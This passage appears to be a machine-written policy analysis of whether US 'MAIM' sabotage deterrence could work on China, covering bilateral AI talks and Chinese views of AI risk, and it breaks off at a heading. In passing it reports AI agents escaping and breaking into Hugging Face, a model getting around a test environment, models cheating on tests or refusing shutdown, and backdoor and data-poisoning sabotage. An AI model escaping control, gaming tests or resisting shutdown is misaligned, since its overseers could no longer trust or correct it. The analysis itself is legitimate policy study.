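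The most detailed Chinese proposals come from a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run this dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* presents a framework by Melanie Sisson, with replies from two Chinese participants and one American. Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, or with a government using a military system that contains AI to disrupt or destroy something by cyber or physical means. If a government used such a system to disable a rival's data center, Sisson's framework would class the attack as the start of a crisis, whereas MAIM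 presents it as a way to prevent a worse one.

Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, thinks governments do not yet have enough data on real failures of military AI to rank the dangers by multiplying probability by seriousness. He would start with the systems closest to use and keep watching immature ones that might advance suddenly. He wants the major powers to agree to strictly prohibit some uses of military AI. To slow the arms race, he suggests giving advance notice of deployments, reporting on operations afterwards and holding joint crisis simulations.

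Sun also wants crisis hotlines to include technical checks that can distinguish a system failure from a deliberate hostile act, a distinction he calls critical to avoiding escalation. This conflicts with MAIM more directly than anything else in his reply. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible, and covert sabotage works best when the victim is not sure that it happened. A government that used it would have to lie or confess when the other side called to ask. After a few such calls, neither side would trust the hotline during a real accident.

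Xiao Qian of Tsinghua begins with the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. Xiao repeats the complaint that American technology controls are meant to contain China, and adds that the resulting mistrust leaves less room for dialogue. Xiao proposes that both governments stop treating the competition as a struggle for survival, mark out the sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate, avoid continually enlarging those areas, and work together on the rest. Xiao also argues that official channels should stay open even in a crisis.

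Hendrycks and Khoja, Sun, and Xiao all call for "red lines", but they mean different things. For Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line is a step in AI development that would justify sabotage. For Sun, it is a military use of AI that everyone renounces, and for Xiao, it is the boundary of a subject closed to cooperation. Diplomats could therefore agree that the two countries need red lines while having incompatible ideas of what they had agreed to.

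Like Ding and Jiang, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, doubts that anyone could easily inspect military AI. He notes that an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. He still proposes measures similar to Sun's, such as giving notice of exercises that involve drone swarms. He would also supplement the November 2024 Xi-Biden understanding on human control of nuclear weapons with a pledge by both countries not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

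Xiao calls the Xi-Biden understanding a valuable precedent for agreement on matters of survival, and the Brookings essay expects no major obstacle to a consensus on the principle of human control. The understanding probably came easily because neither government wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither has to prove that it is complying. Sun shares Ding and Jiang's worry that the person may merely approve what the system suggests. The principle would not restrict MAIM, since an official who orders an attack on a data center satisfies it.

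Chinese diplomats have raised similar concerns in more general terms. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. These two dangers correspond roughly to the two parts of the narrow definition of strategic stability, so Chinese diplomats raise the narrow school's concerns even while China's leaders use the holistic slogan. But Sun's appeal concerned the military use of AI, and urging all governments to be cautious commits China to very little.

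Tsinghua's center took up the same questions in a July 2026 podcast, CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). Xiao hosted Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Topics included new instabilities from military AI and priorities for official talks between China and the United States. The introduction leaves open whether AI will strengthen strategic stability or make miscalculation more likely. It mentions both shorter decision times and the growing transparency of military operations. Greater transparency is a disadvantage for a country that protects its deterrent by hiding it.

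These proposals are all mainly about military uses of AI. Xiao says that the two countries must talk about preventing existential risks and keeping AI under human control, but neither Xiao nor Sun proposes a limit on how companies train frontier models. Nor do they consider what a government should do if its rival broke such a limit, which MAIM at least covers. A supporter of the Track II approach could say that governments must learn to warn each other about drone exercises before they can agree on anything as sensitive as training runs. This is plausible if superintelligence is many years away, but not if a recursion could begin within a few.

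### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments also held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, "China-US AI dialogue gets under way"). This put AI safety under officials who mainly deal with tariffs. It helps that they meet often, but the arrangement ties the talks to the state of trade relations.

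After Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", put the next exchange "in November 2026", and described the channel as one for "AI incidents". The two texts are otherwise almost the same, and in both the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

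*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the talks under the White House's name for them, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Washington had not announced talks about the kind of system that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and the Chinese wording does not suggest that Beijing thought it had.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes, a minor news site, reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did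 not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Events in the summer of 2026 show how such a channel could be used. NDTV's report mentions the OpenAI agents that escaped and broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, that got around a British test environment. If an American model escaped into a Chinese network, Chinese investigators might well take it for an American cyberattack. A prompt call from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake if the caller knew what had happened and the person answering believed the explanation.

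Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions in which AI plays a part. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. One covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other only a "major military operation", which would leave smaller operations to machines. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and He had set up the dialogue so that the two countries could notify each other of AI threats.

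VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the military agreement into writing after the talks. Xinhua's account says Xi asked for better coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it does not mention military decisions. For now, the military pledge rests on the word of American officials. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*, a report on a Hong Kong news site. He also told Reuters that a joint agreement to limit nuclear weapons would be very hard to reach.

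Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". A Chinese scholar of the narrow school might accept that, since a rule about human control can reduce the danger of war regardless of chip restrictions. The holistic school sees the restrictions and the agreement as parts of one relationship, in which Washington cut China's access to chips the same week it asked for cooperation.

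United Daily News reported in November that the governments had set their next AI dialogue for November 27, again under the trade mechanism. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet once more in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether any Chinese author endorses sabotage

None of the Chinese authors discussed so far endorses deterrence by sabotage. The PLA writers who list computing centers as targets are describing war, and they do not claim that threatening those centers would keep the peace. Ding and Jiang want limits on such attacks. Among the American proposals, Mazarr's proposal that rivals promise not to preempt each other's AI progress comes closest to what Sun and Xiao want, though neither mentions it.

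This does not prove that Chinese strategists reject the idea. A systematic search of China's military and strategic journals might find a supporter, most likely in the narrow school, whose members have the strongest reason to fear an American project that threatened China's ability to retaliate.

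## Whether Beijing believes in the danger that the proposals assume

MAIM can work on China only if Chinese leaders hold two beliefs, either of which they could hold without the other. They would threaten an American project only if they thought superintelligence endangered China's survival, whether the United States controlled it or no one did. They would hold back a project of their own only if they expected Washington to disable it.

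Hendrycks and Khoja largely take both assumptions for granted. Chinese texts support them unevenly, and this is the first point on which the American and Chinese positions differ. The Chinese authors below were writing about AI risk, economic competition or American models, so any implications for MAIM are inferred.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. First, Beijing comes to think that an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave China almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. Beijing then attacks American projects and sets them back by six months or more. Finally, Washington gives way because it does not want a world war. Delaney puts the first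 step at about 70 percent and each of the others at about 60 percent, which gives all three together a probability of about one in four.

The 70 percent is a forecast of what Chinese leaders will come to believe. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American laboratories closely, and he thinks an intelligence recursion would probably last long enough for Beijing to notice. But he doubts the Chinese establishment will easily entertain scenarios in which one state dominates all the others. Influential people in China seem more inclined than Americans to think today's language models will never lead to superintelligence, so an American success could take them by surprise. Espionage would help only so far, because spies could learn about a laboratory's progress from stolen documents without learning what an unprecedented technology will do to the balance of power.

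If the first step had only a 30 percent chance, the probability of the whole chain would fall to about 11 percent. Even if the first step were certain, the probability would be only 36 percent. In practice the steps are hard to separate, because leaders who thought American dominance possible but unlikely would be reluctant to risk a war over it. A weak belief at the first step should therefore also lower the probability of the second. Delaney accepts that the strength of China's conviction would affect how far it escalated. He also considers that Beijing might be confident it could catch up soon after an American breakthrough, by imitation or theft. He counts this as a reason for China not to attack, but it could equally keep China from feeling threatened.

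### Dominance

Di Dongsheng's essay on spreading Chinese AI abroad shows the kind of doubt Delaney has in mind. Di describes the American scenario, in which a general model suddenly masters every field, keeps improving itself, and finally delivers a "dimension reduction strike". The phrase comes from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, where an advanced civilization crushes a backward one. Such a strike is close to what American strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. But Di presents the scenario as an American belief and compares it to the Daoist search for immortality. He says that the singularity "may never arrive" and suspects that AI will keep getting closer to the goal without reaching it.

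Di sees a stalemate in computing power, and he thinks China will probably go on the offensive in chips within five years. He thinks data and revenue from the more than six billion people who live outside China and America may decide the contest instead. He therefore wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get those people to use Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary, in everything from household robots to medical diagnosis and even military systems. If America won this contest, China would lose markets and influence. A government might bitterly resent that without believing its survival was threatened.

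Di often talks to officials at the planning commission and the foreign ministry, though that does not show that they agree with him. Official policy is broadly consistent with his view, however. Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) summarizes the government's "AI Plus" program as a plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. If China's leaders were convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest, they would presumably put more emphasis on building it.

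But the two aims are compatible. The scientific part of AI Plus includes automated research and engineering, and Di himself names DeepSeek as a Chinese company pursuing general-purpose AI. He wrote his essay in September 2025, a year before the minister of state security named two American models as a danger, and may have changed his mind since.

Some Chinese writers expect AI to confer a large military advantage. Ding and Jiang think it could decide wars. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that whoever has the algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example, quoted in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, is the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which he thinks AI moved from a supporting role to a key one. Both are claims about winning battles, which is less than claiming that one state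 could disarm a nuclear power.

Chinese academics take the idea of superintelligence seriously. In July 2026 Fudan University published a report on it by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). The title does not show whether Chinese academics expect one country to gain a decisive lead from superintelligence. Some Chinese authors may well expect this, most likely those who write for the armed forces. Going by Di, Chen and the AI Plus program, 70 percent would be too high as an estimate of what Chinese leaders already believe. It is easier to defend as a forecast, because one alarming demonstration could change minds quickly.

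### Loss of control

Chinese officials have written much more about the other danger, that an AI system escapes its makers. On September 9, 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a list of AI risks and countermeasures. The framework puts loss of control last among its "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the social order. It describes AI that might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The official English version calls this "a risk", while the Reuters explainer carried by NDTV more cautiously describes it as a possibility that could not be ruled out.

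TC260 released a second version on September 15, 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). NDTV reported that it now included the possibility that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then begin to gather resources and power. The drafters also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival.

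*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix whose list of principles begins with loss of control. The appendix's drafters propose "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought existential danger into policymaking.

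The third version followed on September 14, 2026, Xinhua reported. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that TC260 now treats loss of control as a core risk and concentrates on AI agents and robots. Two years earlier, loss of control came at the end of a list of ethical problems. The new version discusses actual cases of models that cheated on tests or refused to shut down, according to the South Korean site OhmyNews.

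At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping also told officials to pay close attention to AI's risks and said the technology should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV. Officials adopt the terms a Chinese leader uses at such events, so the phrase probably matters more than anything TC260 writes.

With the "leap" of 2025 and the warning about recursive self-improvement in 2026, Chinese regulators came close to describing the mechanism on which MAIM depends. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a leap that the leading state controls as much as one that it does not. TC260 discusses only the uncontrolled kind. This may be because its drafters doubt that a state could control such a leap, or because military dominance is outside the remit of a civilian standards committee. TC260's silence is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing believes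 in the danger of a controlled leap.

Beijing may not give loss of control much priority. None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the second and note that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. They conclude that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, both in practice and in rhetoric. But they also think the document is meant mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later, which makes it less likely to be just diplomacy. Within four months of the first version, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out.

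Leading Chinese scientists take the danger seriously too. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows that China has a conversation about AI risk like America's, though the American defense analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected it did not. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of AI research in China, has said that people will lose control of machines smarter than they are. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about self-improving machines as early as 2015 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of the country's best work on testing for dangerous abilities.

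Most of these remarks were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so the scientists were probably not trying to impress foreigners. But Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject, since he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, and Logogram finds some of the scientists' proposals vague.

Huang also illustrates how someone could accept the danger and still see no reason for sabotage. He has long expected AI to match humans around 2045. When an interviewer asked whether safety conflicted with progress, he replied that the answer was to build a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. A government that shared his timetable would have little reason to attack a foreign laboratory now.

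Chinese officials have not argued that the danger entitles China to stop someone else's project. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on September 15, 2026 for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control". He wanted all countries to build them together and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He was answering American executives, but read literally, his remark also counts against one country deciding on its own to disable another's project.

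A Chinese strategist could still argue that an American accident would kill Chinese people and that preventing it would be self-defense. This is the most plausible argument for MAIM from Chinese premises, because it requires no belief in American dominance. It would probably require distrust of American safety work and a belief that such an accident could happen soon. But Beijing has a more immediate reason to watch its own laboratories first, since, as Sheehan and Singer observe, AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

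### American sabotage

Chen Yixin's essay of September 13, 2026 is the best public evidence that Beijing fears being attacked with American AI. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police, and he published the essay in 中国网信 (China Cyberspace), the internet regulator's magazine. The Chinese financial site JRJ reproduced the passages on his six risks. He listed cyberattacks after political subversion, and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale, attack and defense are fully automatic, and AI fights AI. He wrote that some countries and organizations can now quickly find such flaws, link them into a path of attack and carry out complex intrusions, which he considered a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure.

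Martin points out that Chen did not say anyone had used either model against China. The passage also does not single out the data centers where Chinese companies train their models. Chen was worried about what American tools could do to networks in general, whereas MAIM concerns sabotaging a rival's AI project to keep it from achieving dominance. Some of the other risks he raised are closer to the ordinary work of a security service, such as foreign spies using AI to collect state secrets and Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign chatbots.

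A Bloomberg report on the essay, published in The Business Times as *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, says that Chen sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. It adds that he did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, which had appeared the day before. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports the view of Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, that Chen was drawing a red line before the September talks. On this reading, Beijing treats AI safety as a confrontation and will not trade data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. Gao may be right about Chen's ministry, but a security minister's job is to look for threats, and the foreign ministry was calling for cooperation two days after the essay appeared.

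The ministry's suspicion of American hackers predates its interest in these models. In October 2025 it publicly accused the US National Security Agency of intruding into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The accusation concerned timekeeping, on which communications and finance depend, and not AI. It is better evidence of what the ministry wants the public to believe than of what the Americans did, because it rests on the Chinese authorities' own account and Beijing has an interest in making such charges when Washington often accuses China of hacking.

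Still, Chinese security officials probably believe that American agencies break into important Chinese systems, and their own work may make this easy to imagine. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on the critical infrastructure of neighboring countries. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such attacks.

The first framework from TC260, which writes China's AI standards, also lists dangers that match some of the methods on which MAIM relies. They include poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, tampering with a model's parameters and malicious consumption of computing power. An American agency might use any of these to covertly sabotage a Chinese training run, but criminals or competitors could use them too, and the framework does not identify who would. It comes closest to accusing a foreign government of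 deliberately holding back AI in its discussion of trade, where it warns that "certain countries" may "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain" through export restrictions and other barriers. OhmyNews calls the equivalent clause in the 2026 version the one most worth noticing, but the warning has been there since 2024.

Beijing therefore has reason to expect hostile American action against its technology, but MAIM would not necessarily restrain it. A threat deters only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by complying. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of a crippling American cyberattack at 60 percent if they race for superintelligence and 50 percent if they do not. They would consider themselves in great danger, but holding back would reduce the risk by only 10 points. Chen describes a danger that comes from American capabilities and exists whatever China builds.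 Someone who thinks this way would see little benefit in restraint, and would want better protection whether or not China was racing.

### What would change the judgment

The clearest evidence that China fears American dominance much more than it now appears to would be an article in a Chinese military journal, or a leaked planning document, that described superintelligence as a way to disarm China and discussed how to prevent this. A change in spending would be harder to explain away than anything an official writes. If Beijing diverted scarce chips from spreading AI through the economy to one or two very large training projects under state protection, this would suggest it no longer shared Di's view of the contest, but it would not show whether Beijing feared American dominance or wanted its own.

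The belief that AI could escape human control would matter more for MAIM if Chinese officials began to describe accidents in American laboratories as a threat to China in particular. They could do so in the AI dialogue with Washington by asking for limits on training or for notice before a laboratory automates its research. The stated fear would look less urgent if TC260's warnings remained voluntary while Chinese companies automated their own research.

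The most telling evidence on sabotage would be a Chinese accusation that an American agency had attacked an AI company, data center or training run. An accusation that the attackers wanted data would resemble the complaints about espionage that the Ministry of State Security already makes. But if the ministry said they had tried to stop a particular model because of what it might become, Beijing would be describing MAIM in practice, even if it didn't use the term.

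## Whether threats of sabotage lead to hardening and secrecy

A government that expects an attack on its AI project can guard the project better or hide it instead of giving it up. The second point of division is how rivals would respond to threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to become more cautious and eventually more willing to accept inspections, while several critics expect them to become more secretive. Chinese behavior is the obvious evidence to examine, but none of the Chinese officials and scholars in the previous sections has explained a protective measure as a response to MAIM, so any connection between American threats and the measures below is inference.

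### Why threats might drive projects into hiding

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that sabotage would usually delay an AI project without ending it. Developers closely monitor a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last undamaged copy. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 percent of the machines it could have damaged. A similar weapon against AI chips would have to spread through different kinds of equipment run by different organizations, and operators could stop it by cutting the power. In two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both countries' projects continued more slowly. MIRI admits this is a small sample.

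MIRI's argument implies that victims of sabotage would have a reason to conceal their work, though MIRI does not predict that they would. If each attack delays a project by only a few months, its owner has no need to give in and could avoid most of the delay with better protection.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers that if superintelligence promises global dominance, the United States and China have strong incentives for extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, as the Americans and Soviets had in the Cold War. They might also deceive each other. China, for example, could release false information to make Washington underestimate its AI. Arnold thinks this would be rational for a country trying to avoid sabotage, although it would make deterrence less stable if the Americans found out.

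Secrecy would add to the problems Arnold already sees in MAIM. Spies can count chips and data centers, but these are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms may matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost far less to develop than its American rivals and surprised senior officials in Washington. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy its work, so a government has reason to shut out foreign spies even if it is willing, in principle, to let its rival watch.

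Poor observation could lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American agencies seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. He also describes a spiral in which each government attacks early because it expects the other to.

Arnold thinks China has an easier task than the United States, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly while Chinese security services can monitor people inside China with few restrictions. Much of the secrecy that critics expect MAIM's threats to provoke in China is therefore already a feature of its political system.

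Wildeford and Delaney consider hiding and hardening as a strategy for the United States. Washington could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, build them to withstand one, and deliberately make it hard for China to judge how advanced they are. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground sites and training spread across several locations as possible methods. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. A Chinese planner could adopt the same strategy, and would have some reason to suspect that Washington was already doing so.

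### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja point to the size of frontier data centers and the cost of protecting them. They also treat hardening as a signal. If a government fortified its project, refused talks and inspections, and ignored limited acts of sabotage, they argue, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" that it was hostile. They add that the poor visibility that worries Arnold would be a problem in any race for superintelligence.

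Governments would spy on each other and keep secrets even without MAIM, but critics can accept this and still argue that an explicit threat makes matters worse. A government that suspects its rival of planning sabotage has less reason to spend billions on protection than one whose rival has announced the plan.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat will also give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack dangerous projects that it cannot identify, and it needs the inspections to identify them. The state could threaten something it can see, such as a data center with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but MIRI compares this to blackmail and expects governments to resist it.

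The claim that hardening reveals hostile intentions is also doubtful, because a fortified data center looks much the same whether its owner wants to dominate the world or fears theft. Hendrycks and Khoja partly avoid this problem by looking at the whole pattern of behavior, including the refusal to talk. But a government that feared American sabotage might refuse inspections because an inspector could report the site's weak points.

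A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, by someone writing as one of MAIM's authors, concedes that AI projects may become less vulnerable, because developers might need less computing power or governments might protect their projects better. The reply says that states should then work to preserve mutual vulnerability, perhaps by agreeing to keep their computing power in a few places and to disclose how much they have and how they use it. This proposal is reasonable, but it means that MAIM will not maintain itself once the technology changes. The reply also suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the leader's advantage. If so, companies that protect their weights from theft, as any competitor would want to, are already hardening their projects.

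### An illustration of the timing problem

Whether hardening prevents an attack or provokes one depends partly on when the attacker has to decide. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *p* the chance that the rival's project would otherwise succeed, *D* the loss to the would-be saboteur if it does, and *C* the cost of the rival's retaliation. Sabotage pays when

*s* × *p* × *D* > *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.5, *D* is 100 and *C* is 30. If *s* is 0.8 for a poorly protected project, the left side is 40, which is more than *C*, so sabotage is worthwhile. If the rival hardens the project until *s* falls to 0.4, the left side is 20 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. With these figures, sabotage is worthwhile only when *s* is above 0.6.

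But hardening a large computing site takes time, and a rival with satellites can watch the work. Until the work is finished, sabotage still has a good chance of success, and the rival knows that this chance will soon disappear. An attack now would bring a net gain of 10, while an attack after completion would bring a loss of 10. Hardening therefore deters an attack once it is finished, but before then it gives a government that would otherwise have waited for better intelligence a reason to strike. Mazarr's strategy of making American AI resilient would go through the same dangerous period.

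Finished protection may not be enough either. If the project comes close to success and *p* rises to 0.8, the left side is 32 even with *s* at 0.4, and sabotage is worthwhile again. Concealment also lowers *s*, because a rival cannot attack a site it cannot find, and it sets no visible deadline. But the rival then has to guess *p*, and at *s* = 0.4 a guess above 0.75 is enough to justify attacking any site it does find.

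The result also depends on *D*, and so on whether leaders believe in superintelligence. A government that thought *D* was only 50 would not attack even the poorly protected project, since the left side would be 20. If Chinese leaders share Di Dongsheng's doubts about the singularity, the United States could probably harden its data centers without provoking them. China would run a greater risk by hardening its own if decision-makers in Washington accepted the argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

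### Where China builds its computing centers

"East Data, West Compute" (东数西算), which the government launched in February 2022, is the Chinese policy that most resembles a defensive dispersal of AI. It moves data processing from the crowded eastern provinces to computing centers in the west, and names eight hub regions, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. The government gives economic reasons for the policy. The east has most of the demand, while the west has land and abundant renewable power, and poorer provinces gain investment. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of Chinese writing on AI, connects the project with the idea of a "national network of computing".

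The 2022 plan may have a military purpose, since western sites are farther from American ships and bases in the Pacific, and China has moved industry inland for defense before, in the "Third Front" campaign that Mao began in 1964. But the plan fits poorly with the theory that China is hiding its AI projects from MAIM. It came out three years before the American proposal, and the government published the locations. It also gathers computing power into a limited number of clusters, which helps foreign intelligence agencies find it. Distance offers no protection against a cyberattack, which would be the most likely form of sabotage in peacetime.

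The Chinese renewable energy company Envision also plans to build 5 gigawatts of computing centers in the desert by 2030, according to *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of the Chinese technology press from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The plan, called GobiX, would combine clean power, energy storage and the electricity grid. Cheap electricity and empty land explain the choice of the desert well enough, and solar panels and cooling equipment on that scale would be easy to see from space.

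Desert sites even fit Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build large data centers far from cities. That advice probably had nothing to do with Envision's plan, but the overlap shows how hard it is to infer strategy from location. A remote site could be a concession to mutual vulnerability, an attempt to get out of range of an attack, or a way to buy cheap power.

Arnold's example of a misleading stockpile also resembles China's situation. A national computing network requires enormous numbers of chips, and building one might look to outside observers like preparation for a single giant training run.

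### Protection rules and domestic chips

China has ordinary cybersecurity rules that harden computer networks. The State Council's regulations on critical information infrastructure, which took effect in September 2021, cover systems in fields such as energy, finance, communications and the defense industry whose failure could seriously harm national security or the economy. Operators must run background checks on people in key security posts, give priority to "secure and trustworthy" products, and submit purchases that might affect national security for review. The rules also forbid anyone to probe these systems for weaknesses without permission.

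These requirements would make covert sabotage harder at any AI data center they covered. But their stated purpose is to prevent cyberattacks and failures across the economy, and they too predate MAIM. The United States protects its power grid and banks for similar reasons. Chen Yixin's warning in September 2026 about AI-driven attacks on this infrastructure gives Chinese regulators a new reason to enforce the rules more strictly, though he was not discussing the sabotage of AI projects.

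Domestic chips would remove another source of leverage for MAIM, the fragile supply chain for AI hardware. According to a June 2026 trade press report that ETO summarizes, Beijing plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in national computing infrastructure and require that 80 percent of the equipment come from Chinese suppliers. The reported aim is to replace imports. The most obvious cause is American export controls, which make the supply of foreign chips unreliable, but China also wants to build a profitable industry.

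Fear of sabotage would give Beijing a further reason to avoid foreign hardware, which could contain hidden flaws. But some of China's largest technology companies were buying restricted Nvidia B300 chips directly that same month, according to another item in the digest. They evidently worried more about falling behind than about tampering by an American agency. Chinese firms' share of the market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10 to 21 percent between 2021 and 2025, so foreign suppliers still held nearly four-fifths.

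The clearest Chinese statement linking secrecy to fear of tampering appears in the military newspaper PLA Daily, in *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (2026) ("The 'digital staff officers' upgrade their algorithms"). Asked why his team of military programmers does not use an existing large model, an engineer named Sima replies that combat data are highly classified and that a hidden "backdoor" could have unthinkable consequences. The team instead trained a model on its own records and survey data. Sima was explaining how to protect a military planning tool already in use, and any army would take similar precautions. He did not say that China had to hide its most advanced research from American saboteurs.

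### Keeping technology and people at home

Beijing has also tried to stop AI technology and expertise from leaving the country. On April 27, 2026, the government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that develops AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo it, ETO reports. This fits the general effort to keep valuable companies out of American hands and gives Beijing something to bargain with. It fits less well with the theory that threats of sabotage lead to secrecy, because Manus was known for a publicly available product, not secret work on frontier models.

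Limits on staff travel come closer to concealment. At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as had happened with a Huawei executive in Canada. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM a few days after this report, so it cannot have prompted the advice.

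The effect on observability could still be considerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could learn about a rival's project by watching its scientists' professional activities. Researchers who don't travel abroad are harder for foreign agencies to approach, and outsiders can infer little from their absence at conferences about whether their work is sensitive. American laboratories have their own reasons to restrict what employees disclose, so both countries could become harder to observe even if neither government is planning a bid for dominance.

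State investment may matter more in the long run. According to ETO, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June 2026, including 30 billion from major institutional investors, among them the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control. A state shareholder might one day ask the company to publish less, but the funding is not evidence that this has happened.

### Open models

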